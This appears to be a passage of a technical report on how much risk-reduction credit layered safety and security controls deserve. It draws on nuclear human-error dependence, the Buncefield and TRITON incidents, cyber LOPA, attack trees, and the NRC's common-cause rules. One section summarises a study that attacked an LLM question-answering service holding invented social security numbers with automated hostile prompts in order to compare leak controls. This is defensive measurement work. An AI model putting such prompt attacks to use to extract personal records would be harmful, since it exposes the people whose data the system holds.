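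The same guidance lists signs that two errors may be linked. The same people may perform both actions, close together in time or in the same place. They may rely on the same cues or procedures, or work under similar conditions, and how they understood the first situation may carry over to the second. If nearly all of these apply, the analyst should generally assume very high or complete dependence. C judges the same payment as the detectors, from the same record, moments later and with their result on the screen. A strict analyst might reasonably choose high dependence, which gives 0.55 successes a year.

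EPRI faults this approach because analysts apply the same probabilities whatever made the first action fail. An operator who has misunderstood the accident is likely to get the next step wrong too, while one who turned the wrong switch may not be. In the NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, analysts assess how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, then adjust the factors that affect performance.

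The five weights also have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate d from the mistakes of students who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. If w students fail the first of two steps, and m of those also fail the second, then

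d = (m − wN) / (w(1 − N))

For one pair of steps, five students failed the first and one of them also failed the second, which gives a d of about 20%. Across the eight pairs listed, d ranges from about 20% to 100%, so every value is above THERP's low and moderate levels.

These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. One of the two results of 100% rests on a single student who failed both steps, and the list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure. Yang and Park also assumed that N was 0.001, a standard value from another method, although students failed the first steps in these pairs 6% to 33% of the time. If students fail the second step 20% of the time whether or not they fail the first, the estimate of 20% falls to zero. Yang and Park acknowledge that they did not measure N, and are collecting more data.

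Because there is so little evidence, the THERP levels are most useful for showing how much an answer depends on an assumption. In the running example, the result ranges from 0.1 to 1 success a year, depending on how strongly we assume C depends on the detectors.

### Floors under joint human error

A long chain of human actions can produce a very small probability of failure even after the analyst has allowed for dependence. In the NRC's example, four errors, each with a cautious probability of 0.1, multiply to one in 10,000 if nobody checks whether they are linked. Analysts usually discard accident sequences whose frequency falls below a cut-off, so a sequence given too low a figure disappears from the results and reviewers never see it.

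The NRC therefore suggested a floor of about one in 100,000 for the joint probability of all the human errors in a sequence, unless the analyst can justify a lower figure. It reasoned that analysts cannot easily rule out events that their methods ignore, such as an operator's heart attack. EPRI describes such a floor as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of.

If five reviewers in a row each independently miss 10% of attempts, together they would miss one in 100,000. That is the NRC's floor, so a sixth reviewer would earn no credit. But if each reviewer after the first is moderately dependent on the one before, the five together would miss about 27 in 100,000, so dependence would limit the credit long before the floor did.

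A floor of one in 100,000 on the probability of a combination of errors can be criticised as arbitrary. EPRI found that the limits in use reflected judgement and that none rested on objective evidence. Presley and colleagues likewise found no particular technical basis for one in 100,000 or for the other common choice, one in a million. Of the six American utilities EPRI surveyed, three had no floor, and the other three used values from one in 100,000 down to one in two million.

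A floor can also distort the results. Suppose two accident sequences begin with the same event and the same two human errors, and differ only in the third error. Each has a calculated joint error probability below the floor, so the analyst raises both to one in 100,000, for a total of two in 100,000. But if the floor represents the chance of a heart attack, a single heart attack would cause both sequences, and the correct total is one in 100,000. A large model may contain many such combinations. The floor also gives the same value to a sequence with two chances of recovery as to one with five, which hides the benefit of the extra chances. And because the cause behind the floor is unknown, plant managers can't tell from it what to improve.

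EPRI reports that the floor has moved some NRC inspection findings from the lowest significance category to the next. EPRI's members are power companies, which would prefer the lower category, but the double counting can be confirmed by arithmetic.

Presley and colleagues would leave the floor out of the main calculation, then run the model again with it. If the decision stays the same, the analysts record the result and stop. If it changes, they examine the sequences responsible and describe how the operators could fail and what could help them recover, such as fresh cues or a new shift. This is a sensible compromise because it considers the discarded sequences without basing the decision on an arbitrary number alone.

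### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. According to *Buncefield* (2011), the Competent Authority's report on the investigation by HSE and the Environment Agency, the tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning while the tank went on filling. At 5:37 petrol began to pour from vents in the roof. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:01. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

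The depot had several layers of protection against such an accident.

| Layer | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge with three alarms | Show the level and warn supervisors as it rose | The stuck reading stayed below all three alarm levels |
| Supervisors | Stop the delivery in time | They relied on the alarms, and other windows on the screen covered the display for Tank 912 |
| Emergency stop button on the screen | Close the tank valves | Nobody had ever connected it |
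| Independent high-level switch | Sound a final alarm and shut off the pipelines | A lever had been left where it disabled the switch |
| Bunds, the walls around the tanks | Hold spilled liquid | They leaked at joints, bolt holes and pipe openings |
| Drains and a lagoon | Keep liquid on the site | They were far too small |

An analyst could not have counted the first two as separate layers. All three alarms took their reading from the gauge, and the supervisors waited for the alarms, so a single stuck gauge defeated them all. The supervisors also had no independent figure for the flow in that pipeline, and did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

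The high-level switch, however, was a separate device, and the stuck gauge did not affect it. Technicians tested the switch with a lever. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the working position, because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this, and the contractor that installed the switch, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Routine tests could therefore leave the switch disabled, while the site's records might show that it had passed every test. Analysts ask for this kind of evidence before they give credit to a control.

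An analyst might have given the gauge and supervisors a combined PFD of 0.1 and the switch a PFD of 0.01 (invented but typical figures), and concluded that both layers would fail on one demand in 1,000. With the switch disabled, protection depended entirely on the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week.

Poor management of the equipment was common to both failures. Motherwell installed the switch and also maintained the gauge, but never investigated why the gauge kept sticking. Supervisors often freed it themselves and did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. In 2004 the depot had used Tank 912 for about three months with a high-level switch that staff knew was broken. Auditors checked that safety procedures existed but not whether anyone followed them.

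The Competent Authority also describes how the depot came to depend more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often disabled. Nobody in management looked at the two problems together.

The supervisors used a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that tanks were nearly full, and one asked for a second high-level switch because he no longer trusted the gauge, so they had not simply become complacent. But they worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, at a depot whose throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s. They sometimes let a tank fill past its "high" alarm because they were short of space, and their written procedures did not specify when this was acceptable.

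After the petrol escaped, each failure helped to cause the next. Pressing the fire alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The fire then destroyed the sealant in the bund joints. The site lost electricity, which stopped the pumps that could have removed water from the bunds. Fuel drained into the lagoon meant to supply firefighting water, and when the lagoon overflowed, it flooded the fire pump house.

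A bund's record of holding rainwater would therefore have been a poor guide to whether it would hold burning petrol. Staff had already seen leaks in one of the bunds. The operators' risk assessments had never considered a fire in more than one tank. Yet one bund with metal strips sealing its joints did not leak significantly during the fire. The bunds could have been an effective layer if their builders had designed them for the conditions that would follow when the earlier layers failed.

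The Competent Authority repeated a recommendation, made after an earlier refinery disaster, that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms. Tank 912's switch was already designed to meet both conditions. It also needed an owner who understood how it worked and checked after each test that it was ready to operate.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in Japan was closer to a pure common-cause failure. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. Some air-cooled generators in another building stayed dry but could not be used because their switchgear was under water. Three reactors melted down. Closer attention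 to small faults, which might well have prevented the explosion at Buncefield, would not have prevented the flooding at Fukushima. The plant needed power equipment that a single flood could not reach. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived along with enough of its switchgear, and operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool.

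## Crediting controls against an attacker

The stuck gauge at Buncefield and the flood at Fukushima were accidents. An attacker can choose when and how to challenge a control, study it beforehand, and try again after failing. Security specialists call attackers adaptive if they change their method in response to the defence. A detector's miss rate against them also depends on which attempts they choose to make, so a rate of 10% is no longer a fixed property of the detector.

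In the earlier example, each detector missed 4% of the easy attempts and 64% of the hard ones, and a tenth of attempts were hard. With C independent, 0.424 attempts succeeded a year. If attackers learn which attempts are hard and make only those, A and B together miss 41%, and 4.1 attempts succeed a year. If C also misses 64% of these attempts, 26 succeed. The detectors haven't changed, and a tester who repeated the original test would still measure a 10% miss rate for each.

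Retries matter as much as the choice of method. Suppose layers A, B and C each miss 10% of attempts independently. An attacker who has to beat all three at once and learns nothing from failing needs 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can beat one layer at a time and reuse what works needs about ten tries per layer, or 30 in all. This requires tricks that still work when combined, and some way to tell which layer stopped a failed attempt. Someone who has bought copies of A and B can do much of this work in private, so the system's owner sees only the finished attempt.

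A miss rate for a security control therefore needs conditions attached, such as what the attacker knew and how many tries the attacker had.

### Where probability still applies

Probability can describe deliberate attacks because the system's owner does not know who will attack, when or how, so new kinds of intrusion arrive unpredictably from the owner's point of view. Some security specialists disagree, arguing that probability does not apply to deliberate acts at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, compare this with an older objection that software failures were "systematic" and so could not be random. A faulty program does fail every time it meets the same conditions, but nobody knows when those conditions will next arise.

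Many of these events happen only once, so Littlewood and Strigini treat the probabilities as degrees of belief. They consider estimates more reliable for vandalism by large numbers of people, which leaves plenty of data and is often predictable, than for a one-off attack by a hostile government, where statistical extrapolation is close to impossible. Once attackers discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the average time to the first successful intrusion and the rate of intrusions afterwards are different measures.

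The internet's 13 root name servers illustrate the value of redundancy, since any one of them was meant to be able to keep the service running. Fires at 13 separate sites are nearly independent. Physically attacking all 13 sites takes about 13 times the effort of attacking one, and guessing 13 well-chosen passwords takes about 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if every server runs software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who can enter one can enter the rest with almost no extra effort. An attacker might also be able to subvert the whole set by corrupting one server, in which case each additional server is another place to break in.

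Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make controls differ. Designers can keep the controls separate, with different teams or power supplies, which at best makes their failures independent. They can force the controls to use different methods, which in theory allows them to fail together less often than independent controls would. Or, if they know each control's weaknesses, they can tailor the next one to catch what it misses.

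The formula for shared difficulty from the earlier section applies directly to intrusion detectors. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack, because an average doesn't show how much the detectors' misses overlap. In this hypothetical example, two types of attack are equally common, and the detectors miss independently within each type.

| Detector | Misses of malware | Misses of stolen passwords | Average |
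|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| E | 6% | 20% | 13% |
| F | 30% | 4% | 17% |
| D and E together | 0.24% | 4% | 2.12% |
| D and F together | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1% |

F is the worst detector on its own, but it is the best one to pair with D. It is an even better choice against attackers who know these figures. They would use stolen passwords against D and E and succeed 4% of the time, but they could succeed at most 1.2% of the time against D and F.

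The owner can also find an upper limit on the combined miss rate without assuming independence, by applying the upper Fréchet bound (the smaller of the two controls' miss rates) to each type of attack. D and F together miss at most 4% of each type, and so at most 4% overall. For D and E, the same method gives a limit of 12%, which is no better than D alone.

### One route to two layers

In 2017, intruders in the network of a Saudi petrochemical plant reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's safety system, and used it to install malware, later named TRITON, on the safety controllers. The malware could have let them alter or disable the logic that shuts the plant down in an emergency. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led to the malware's discovery. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block remote reprogramming, but staff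 had left it in the position that allowed changes.

An intruder with a network route to both the control and safety systems can use the control system to create a dangerous condition and disable the safety system. Multiplying the two systems' PFDs would give far too low a risk for such an attack, even if they share no sensor, processor or valve and their records of random breakdowns show no connection.

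Primatech notes that access security, one of the seven attributes for protection layers, already includes protection against cyber attacks. Analysts still need a way to decide whether a safeguard provides this protection. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA), IEC 61511 now requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. A 2017 ISA technical report describes a procedure for finding scenarios in which the starting event and every barrier are "hackable".

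Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a similar method, the security PHA review. In a process hazard analysis (PHA), a plant's engineers list possible accidents and the safeguards against them. For each accident, the reviewers ask whether someone who had taken over the plant's computers could cause it and, if so, whether that person could also defeat every safeguard. They drop the scenario as soon as they find one safeguard that a hacker could not defeat.

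Marszal counts control loops, automatic shutdown functions and operators' responses to alarms as hackable. An operator can't respond to an alarm that an attacker has silenced. Relief valves, check valves and mechanical trips that stop an overspeeding machine are not hackable, because no computer controls them.

In his main example, hydrogen cools a chemical reactor between beds of catalyst. If an attacker closes a hydrogen valve, the reaction can run away until the vessel melts. The safeguards are two alarms and an automatic shutdown, all hackable. No relief valve could stop a runaway reaction, so the team adds an analogue copy of the shutdown function. A second temperature sensor feeds a simple relay, which closes the shut-off valve by cutting its power. Both versions use the same valve, so the copy would earn little extra credit against a stuck valve, but hacking the digital version does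 not disable the copy.

Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, argue that cyber attacks had so far caused little physical damage to process plants because the plants had safeguards designed before computers. That is plausible, but it may also be that few attackers had seriously tried. De Salis (2021), in *CYBER and IEC61511*, likewise argues that plants need several safeguards of different types.

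The review is limited because it gives only a yes-or-no answer. If an attack disables everything except a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01, about one such attack in 100 will still burst the vessel. The plant may have been relying on three other layers to make that risk acceptable. A safeguard that can't be hacked may also be unreliable. In the LOPA worksheet described earlier, two check valves received no credit because nobody inspected or tested them, yet the same valves would be enough to remove a scenario from a security review. Reviewers should ask for evidence that a safeguard can't be hacked and that it works reliably.

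### Grading protection by attacker

If every safeguard in a scenario is hackable, the reviewers assign a security level from IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. The level depends on how bad the accident would be. In Marszal's reactor example, a fire that might kill one person requires level 2, and a toxic cloud that might kill several people outside the plant requires level 4. Each zone of the control system takes the highest level that any of its scenarios requires.

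The levels describe the attacker that the system should withstand. Marszal gives these definitions, which also mention motivation.

| Level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Eavesdropping or casual exposure | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | Generic |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control |

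A separate part of the standard turns these descriptions into design requirements. Security levels resemble the safety integrity levels described earlier, but they are sets of requirements rather than bands of failure probability. An analyst can multiply by the PFD of a SIL 3 function but has no corresponding number for SL 3.

Naming the attacker is an improvement on a single miss rate. Suppose the 90 easy attempts in the running example come from opportunists and the 10 hard ones from skilled attackers, and C has the same miss rates as the detectors on each group. Opportunists then succeed about once in 170 years, and skilled attackers about 2.6 times a year. The average miss rate of 10% describes neither group. But IEC 62443 does not supply the two miss rates, and a system can meet all the requirements of a level without anyone having measured how often real attackers get through.

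### Adding the chance of compromise

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, keep the arithmetic of LOPA and add attacks to it. In their method, a layer can fail because it breaks down or because an attacker has compromised it. If the chance of a breakdown is p and the chance of a compromise is c, and the two are independent, the layer fails with probability

p + c − pc

A safety system with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 and a 1% chance of compromise fails on about 1.1% of demands, and better hardware could lower that only to about 1%.

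The full calculation also has to allow for the connection between the two systems. Plants usually keep their control and safety systems physically separate but let them exchange data. An attacker can attack the safety system directly, or compromise the control system first and use its trusted link. The safety system's PFD from ordinary breakdowns, p, must then satisfy

p ≤ [T − g₁s − g₂t(1 − s)] / [(1 − s)(g₃ − g₂t)]

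Tantawy and colleagues applied this to a simulated chemical reactor run by real industrial control equipment at Qatar University. An overflow in such a reactor could kill two or more people. The rates in the table are per million years.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Highest acceptable accident rate | 1 |
| s | Chance that a direct attack compromises the safety system | 0.003 |
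| t | Chance that an attacker who has the control system goes on to compromise the safety system | 0.0426 |
| g₁ | Accident rate if direct attacks always compromised the safety system | 149 |
| g₂ | Accident rate from direct attacks on the control system if they always spread to the safety system | 7.6 |
| g₃ | Accident rate if the safety system was always broken down | 117 |

With these values, the safety system needs a risk reduction factor of about 500. Ordinary LOPA, which ignores cyber attacks, requires only 113. The factor is higher because direct attacks use up about 45% of the acceptable accident rate and attacks through the control system another 32%, leaving 23% for ordinary breakdowns. If nobody could compromise the safety system, attacks on the control system would still raise the required factor to 117.

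The formula assumes that the control and safety systems fail independently, and that all other layers are independent of both. It also uses the same probabilities of compromise whatever starts the sequence, although the safety system is surely more likely to be compromised when an attacker inside the network starts it than when an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position. The worksheet credits human intervention with a factor of ten even when the sequence starts with an attack. Marszal would reject this credit if the operators relied on an alarm.

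The result is also very sensitive to s. By the same formula, raising s from 0.3% to 0.4% increases the required factor from 500 to almost 1,400. At about 0.46%, attacks alone would cause accidents at the maximum acceptable rate, so no safety system would be reliable enough. Tantawy and colleagues recommend designs well away from this limit, but acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data on how likely attacks are to succeed. Nobody could therefore confidently distinguish 0.3% from 0.46%. The formula is more useful for showing that better hardware cannot make up for poor security than for setting the factor.

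### Attack trees and attack graphs

Analysts often estimate the chance of a compromise by drawing an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it below. It works like a fault tree, with an AND gate where the attacker needs every step and an OR gate where any one is enough. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the chances that each step fails and subtracts the result from one. An attack graph maps the positions an attacker can reach in a network and the steps between them, so several routes can share a step.

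One of Tantawy and colleagues' trees covers an attacker who has compromised the safety system and wants to reach the control system. The attacker must intercept the traffic between the two systems (probability 0.5), understand its protocol (0.5), and succeed with at least one of three methods (0.5, 0.125 and 0.5). The chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.875 × 0.5, or about 0.78, so the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.78, or about 0.20.

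The published figure of 0.2813 is exactly the result of a calculation that adds the three methods' probabilities to get 1.125, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Correcting this would reduce the safety system's required factor only from 500 to about 445, but the mistake shows how easily a precise-looking figure can be wrong.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. In the tree for a direct attack on the control system, an insider could help the attacker obtain the controller's configuration and also copy the keys needed to log in. If each kind of help has a probability of 0.5, an analyst who treats them as independent will calculate a 25% chance that the attacker gets both. If one dishonest employee would provide both, the correct figure is 50%.

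Skill has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose one attacker in ten can complete each of three steps. If the ability to complete each step is independent of the others, one attacker in 1,000 can complete all three, but if the same skilled tenth can complete every step, one in ten can.

Assuming independence overstates an attacker's chances when there are alternative routes. Three routes that each work half the time give the attacker an 87.5% chance if they are independent, but only 50% if the same skill decides all three. An analyst who assumes independence throughout a large attack graph therefore understates the risk from long chains of steps and overstates how much the attacker gains from having many routes. These errors may not cancel. It is safer to calculate the chance of success separately for each type of attacker, as Littlewood and Strigini do for detectors.

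### Coverage and upkeep

A control may stop 90% of attempts in a test but far fewer across a whole company, because some computers lack it and some copies are out of date. The FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM) takes this into account. It is part of Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for expressing cyber risk in numbers. The FAIR Institute's *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* separates a control's intended efficacy from its efficacy when degraded, for example when nobody has updated the anti-malware software. Together, the two give the control's operational efficacy, which is what counts towards risk reduction.

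CRML's *Control effectiveness*, the documentation for an open-source cyber risk model, multiplies three figures: how well the control works when it is running, how much of the system it covers, and whether it is running. Suppose a company installs a control on 90% of its computers, 95% of the installations work, and a working installation stops 90% of attempts. The control's overall effectiveness is

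0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77

The control lets through 23% of attempts, so its risk reduction factor is about 4.3, not the 10 suggested by the test. Of 100 attempts, 10 reach a computer without the control, 4.5 reach one where it doesn't work, and 8.55 get past a working installation. A better product could reduce only the last group, so even a perfect one would give a factor of only 6.9.

The multiplication is valid only if attackers choose computers without regard to coverage. An attacker who can find the unprotected 10% and attack only those computers faces no control.

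The gaps in one control may also match the gaps in the next. Suppose all three layers in the running example have these figures. If their gaps and misses are independent, about 1.2 attempts succeed a year (100 × 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.23). But if the same 10% of computers are missing from the company's inventory, and so from all three installations, about 10.3 succeed, almost all of them on computers with none of the three controls. Finding the missing computers would help far more than adding a fourth layer installed from the same inventory.

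Putting one product on every computer can remedy poor coverage, but it also creates a common cause of failure. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software, which runs deep inside the operating system. Although no attacker was involved, the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

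A backup computer with the same software and the same update would have crashed too. Suppose a company has a main server and a standby that fail independently, and each is down 1% of the time. Both would be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a shared update also disables both for one day every ten years, that adds an average of 144 minutes a year, nearly three times as much. The company could reduce this by updating the standby a day later, but the standby would then also get new protection a day later. An attacker who gained control of a supplier's updates could disable both machines deliberately, and the rate of accidental failures would not predict how soon that would happen.

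### Whether numerical credit is meaningful

The case against using numbers is strongest for the frequency of attacks. Marszal and McGlone list the frequency of deliberate attack among the inherent problems of existing cyber risk analysis. Tantawy and colleagues suggest estimating insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours, but concede that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of attacks from outside. That rate also changes with events. The 100 attempts a year in the running example are an assumption. A real owner may have no good reason to choose 100 over 10 or 1,000, and the final figure will be wrong by the same factor as the estimate.

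Littlewood and Strigini reply that owners make judgements about security anyway, and ask what "sufficiently secure" means without probabilities. They value the models because some comparisons hold over a wide range of assumptions, and because writing down the reasoning lets other people challenge it. In the example with detectors D, E and F, D and F remain the better pair unless malware makes up more than 77% of attacks, so an owner can use that result without knowing the exact mix. Littlewood and Strigini don't claim that the models can predict how many attacks a particular system will miss.

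The FAIR Institute's *The FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* also criticises lists of recommended controls for not showing how much each control reduces risk. It compares relying on them to practising medicine with knowledge of anatomy but not physiology. The criticism is fair, but a model of controls does not by itself provide the missing measurements. *Control Physiology* (2026) says FAIR-CAM has so far remained theoretical, and presents the first simulation of its main ideas. In the simulation, controls drift out of their proper settings, depend on monitoring that may itself have degraded, and compete for a limited repair budget. These interactions create weaknesses that a fixed effectiveness figure would miss, though a simulation can't show how common those weaknesses are in real companies.

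An estimate of how a control performs under stated conditions is easier to defend than an estimate of how many attacks will succeed each year. Testers can check the claim that control A misses 10% of a given set of attacks when the attacker has one try and cannot see the result. Converting that figure into successful attacks per year requires assumptions about the attackers, which may be little better than guesses.

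In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) built a question-answering service with a small version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 and gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked it with Garak, a program that automatically sends hostile prompts, then repeated the attacks with each of three controls in place. They estimated the chance of success from s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is never zero, and combined these estimates with published figures for the cost of data breaches.

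| Control | Reduction in expected loss | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Access control on the documents | 94% | 17 |
| Automatic removal of personal details | 57% | 2.3 |
| NeMo Guardrails, a filter on the answers | about 0.5% | 1.0 |

The last two percentages follow from the published returns on each control, which assume that every control costs $30,000. A checklist that recorded only the presence of the three controls would not have shown these large differences.

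The factors would not transfer to another system. Moulton and colleagues modelled access control by making the personal records unavailable to every request, so the factor of 17 does not allow for mistakes about who may see them. They note that the effectiveness of filters such as NeMo Guardrails depends heavily on how they are configured. Garak ran with its standard settings, whereas a determined attacker would have redesigned the prompts for each control. The researchers tested the controls one at a time, so multiplying 17 by 2.3 would be unjustified. Both controls protect the same personal records, so removing personal details may add little once access control has blocked the records.

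## What a demonstrated bypass does to credit

A control's credit is based on its record so far. A demonstrated bypass, a repeatable way past the control that someone has shown to work, can make much of that record irrelevant. But a bypass usually first appears as a single failure, which may mean very little on its own.

### A random miss or a repeatable method

If a detector catches all 1,000 attempts in a test, the rule for clean runs gives 95% confidence that it misses less than about 0.3% of such attempts. With one miss, that limit would be about 0.5%. For detector A in the running example, which already misses 10% of attempts, one extra miss in 1,000 would raise the estimate from 10% to 10.1%. An analyst who attributes the extra miss to chance has no reason to change A's credit, because the probability of failure on demand already accounts for such misses.

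Now suppose the failure came from a method that others can repeat. For anyone who knows the method, A's miss rate approaches 1. The 999 attempts that the detector caught are no evidence against this, because none of them used the method. If a share s of attempts use a method that always beats A, and A misses 10% of the rest, its overall miss rate is

s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

This is 10.9% if one attempt in 100 uses the method, 19% if one in ten does, and 100% if all of them do. A's risk reduction factor can therefore fall from 10 to 1 as knowledge of the method spreads, even if A itself doesn't change. Since credit always applies to a particular scenario, the analyst can treat attempts that use the method as a separate scenario and give A no credit in it.

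Some bypasses avoid the control instead of causing it to make an error. The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a handbook for laboratories that test the security of computer products, describes a user who starts a background program that reads highly sensitive data, then logs out and logs back in at a lower clearance. If the program is still running, it continues to send data that the user should no longer receive. The access check worked correctly when the program started, but nothing made it run again, so testing the check itself, however many times, would not have revealed the bypass.

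### Questions to ask about a failure

Whether a bypass can be repeated determines whether it is a method. The other questions in this table help establish how many attackers could use it, and on what.

| Question | A loses less credit if | A loses more credit if |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work again? | The next similar attempt fails | It works repeatedly, even with changes |
| What does each use cost? | Weeks of expert work | A few minutes |
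| What access does it need? | An insider's knowledge or a private copy of A | Only what any customer has |
| How many cases does it cover? | One unusual type of payment | Any payment |
| Would the owner notice? | It leaves traces that staff check | It looks like ordinary business |
| Who knows about it? | Only the testers | Anyone who can read a website |

After a payment gets past A, testers learn more by changing its amount, recipient and wording than by submitting it again. If A missed attempts purely at random, the same payment would get through three more times in a row only once in 1,000 tries. But if A follows fixed rules, an identical payment will always get through, whether the blind spot covers one payment or a million. If 18 of 20 variants get through, the method is general. A narrow blind spot still matters if attackers can submit the same payment repeatedly.

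The easier a bypass is to detect, the fewer times attackers can use it before they lose it. If staff recognise half of all successful uses afterwards and close the gap as soon as they do, two uses will succeed on average. If they recognise only one in 50, the average is 50.

An assessment of a bypass can go out of date. A secret method may become public, which can't be reversed. The effort required also tends to fall, because the first attacker has to discover the method and later ones only have to copy it. An estimate of weeks of expert work may therefore apply only to the first use.

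### What one failure implies about the next layer

A bypass of A also raises doubts about B, even if nobody has shown a way past B. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal rule for the equivalent problem with safety equipment. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination* (NUREG-2225) explains how NRC staff judge the seriousness of a lapse that has disabled one of several redundant components. They recalculate the chance that the others would fail too, based on the underlying deficiency, such as poor control of maintenance, rather than the particular part that broke.

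In one of the report's examples, an emergency diesel generator failed to start during a monthly test because paint had stuck two of its fuel control rods. Workers had painted the generator right after the previous successful test, so it had probably been out of action for about a month. An inspection found that nobody had recently painted the other generator in the group.

The NRC does not treat this as an isolated failure, even though only one generator had been painted and fresh paint could not have disabled the other. The plant's procedures required staff to check that both generators still worked after maintenance, and staff had not done so. With a different schedule, workers might have painted both, or done some other job on both, without checking either. The missing check was the shared cause, and it could have left the second generator disabled by an undetected fault in a different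 part.

The recalculation uses alpha factors, the shares of failure events that disable a given number of components. For a pair in which each generator fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is normally

(α₁Q)² + α₂Q

Once one generator has failed because of a lapse, the chance that the other fails too becomes

α₁Q + α₂

As an invented example, suppose each generator fails to start once in 200 attempts (Q = 0.005) and 1% of failure events disable both (α₂ = 0.01). Bäckström and colleagues, who develop risk software for nuclear plants, describe three ways to treat the second generator, and these give very different results with these figures.

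| Treatment of shared failures | Chance that the second generator fails |
|---|---|
| Leave their probability unchanged | 0.5% |
| Recalculate it given the first failure, as the NRC does | 1.5% |
| Assume that a shared failure has occurred | 100% |

The NRC's method triples the estimated chance that the second generator fails, but still leaves a 98.5% chance that it works. This helps explain why a successful test of the second generator does not remove the extra risk, which is the most contested part of the rule. Plants usually run such a test, and the NRC expects the generator to pass, because shared failures are uncommon even after a lapse. Its analysts count a failure as certain once it has happened, but treat a success as partly luck. If they gave full credit for every success, any incident that did not damage the reactor core would count as having had no risk.

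Bäckström and colleagues' own risk monitoring software treats the test differently. If a component fails, the plant's staff can record that related components have passed a test, and the software then stops raising the probability of a shared failure. This is reasonable for staff who must decide whether to keep the reactor running, because the test shows that the second generator works now. But the NRC wants to know how much danger the lapse created, and a test after the event can't show that staff would have checked the second generator after its next paint job.

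Another of the NRC's examples applies the rule more broadly. One generator leaked oil because a plastic plug, meant only for shipping, had been left on an oil strainer for a year. The other four generators had proper metal caps. The NRC still treated the cause as shared, because the plant had not ordered the right part or noticed the mistake at delivery, and it used the same purchasing system for all five generators.

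The same reasoning applies to detectors. Suppose someone finds that A ignores payments below a certain size. A quick test may show that B does not, but the NRC's approach would be to ask why nobody had noticed the gap in A. If the same team chose the test cases for both detectors and left out whole categories of payment, B may have a different gap. B's good result on small payments would then be little evidence of how well it handles refunds, for example.

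### The industry's objection

Krueger and Slider (2017) presented the nuclear industry's case in *Common Cause Failure Methods Impacting SDP Evaluations*, a set of slides for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Besides the complaint about mixed causes described earlier, they argued that the NRC's figures can overestimate risk because they are national averages that ignore a plant's own defences. As a result, plants and the regulator put a great deal of effort into disputes that may be out of proportion to the danger. They also said the method can discourage behaviour that improves safety. One can imagine a plant looking less hard for faults because each one it finds counts against it.

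They proposed showing the result for a range of assumptions. Their example is a chart of how much a lapse adds to the risk of core damage as the probability of a shared failure rises from its normal value to 233 times that value, with a line marking the threshold between the lowest category of seriousness and the next. By the formula above, recalculating after a single failure multiplies the probability of a shared failure in a pair by 1/Q, so the probability rises by a larger factor when the equipment is normally more reliable. A multiplier of 233 would correspond to components that each fail about once in 233 demands.

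Krueger and Slider would then use other evidence to choose a point within the range. They list signs that one person made an isolated mistake, inspections of modified equipment, advice from the manufacturer, and the time a second failure would have taken to develop.

The NRC concedes that its averages may be too high or too low for a particular case, but argues that leaving the probability unchanged would always understate the risk. It also refuses extra credit for routine defences, such as staggered tests, different parts or separate maintenance crews, because plants have used these for years and the historical failure data already include their effect. A plant could get an exception if it had a defence that goes well beyond normal practice, or if it showed that the components differ in a way that keeps them from sharing the cause, but the NRC expects such cases to be extremely rare.

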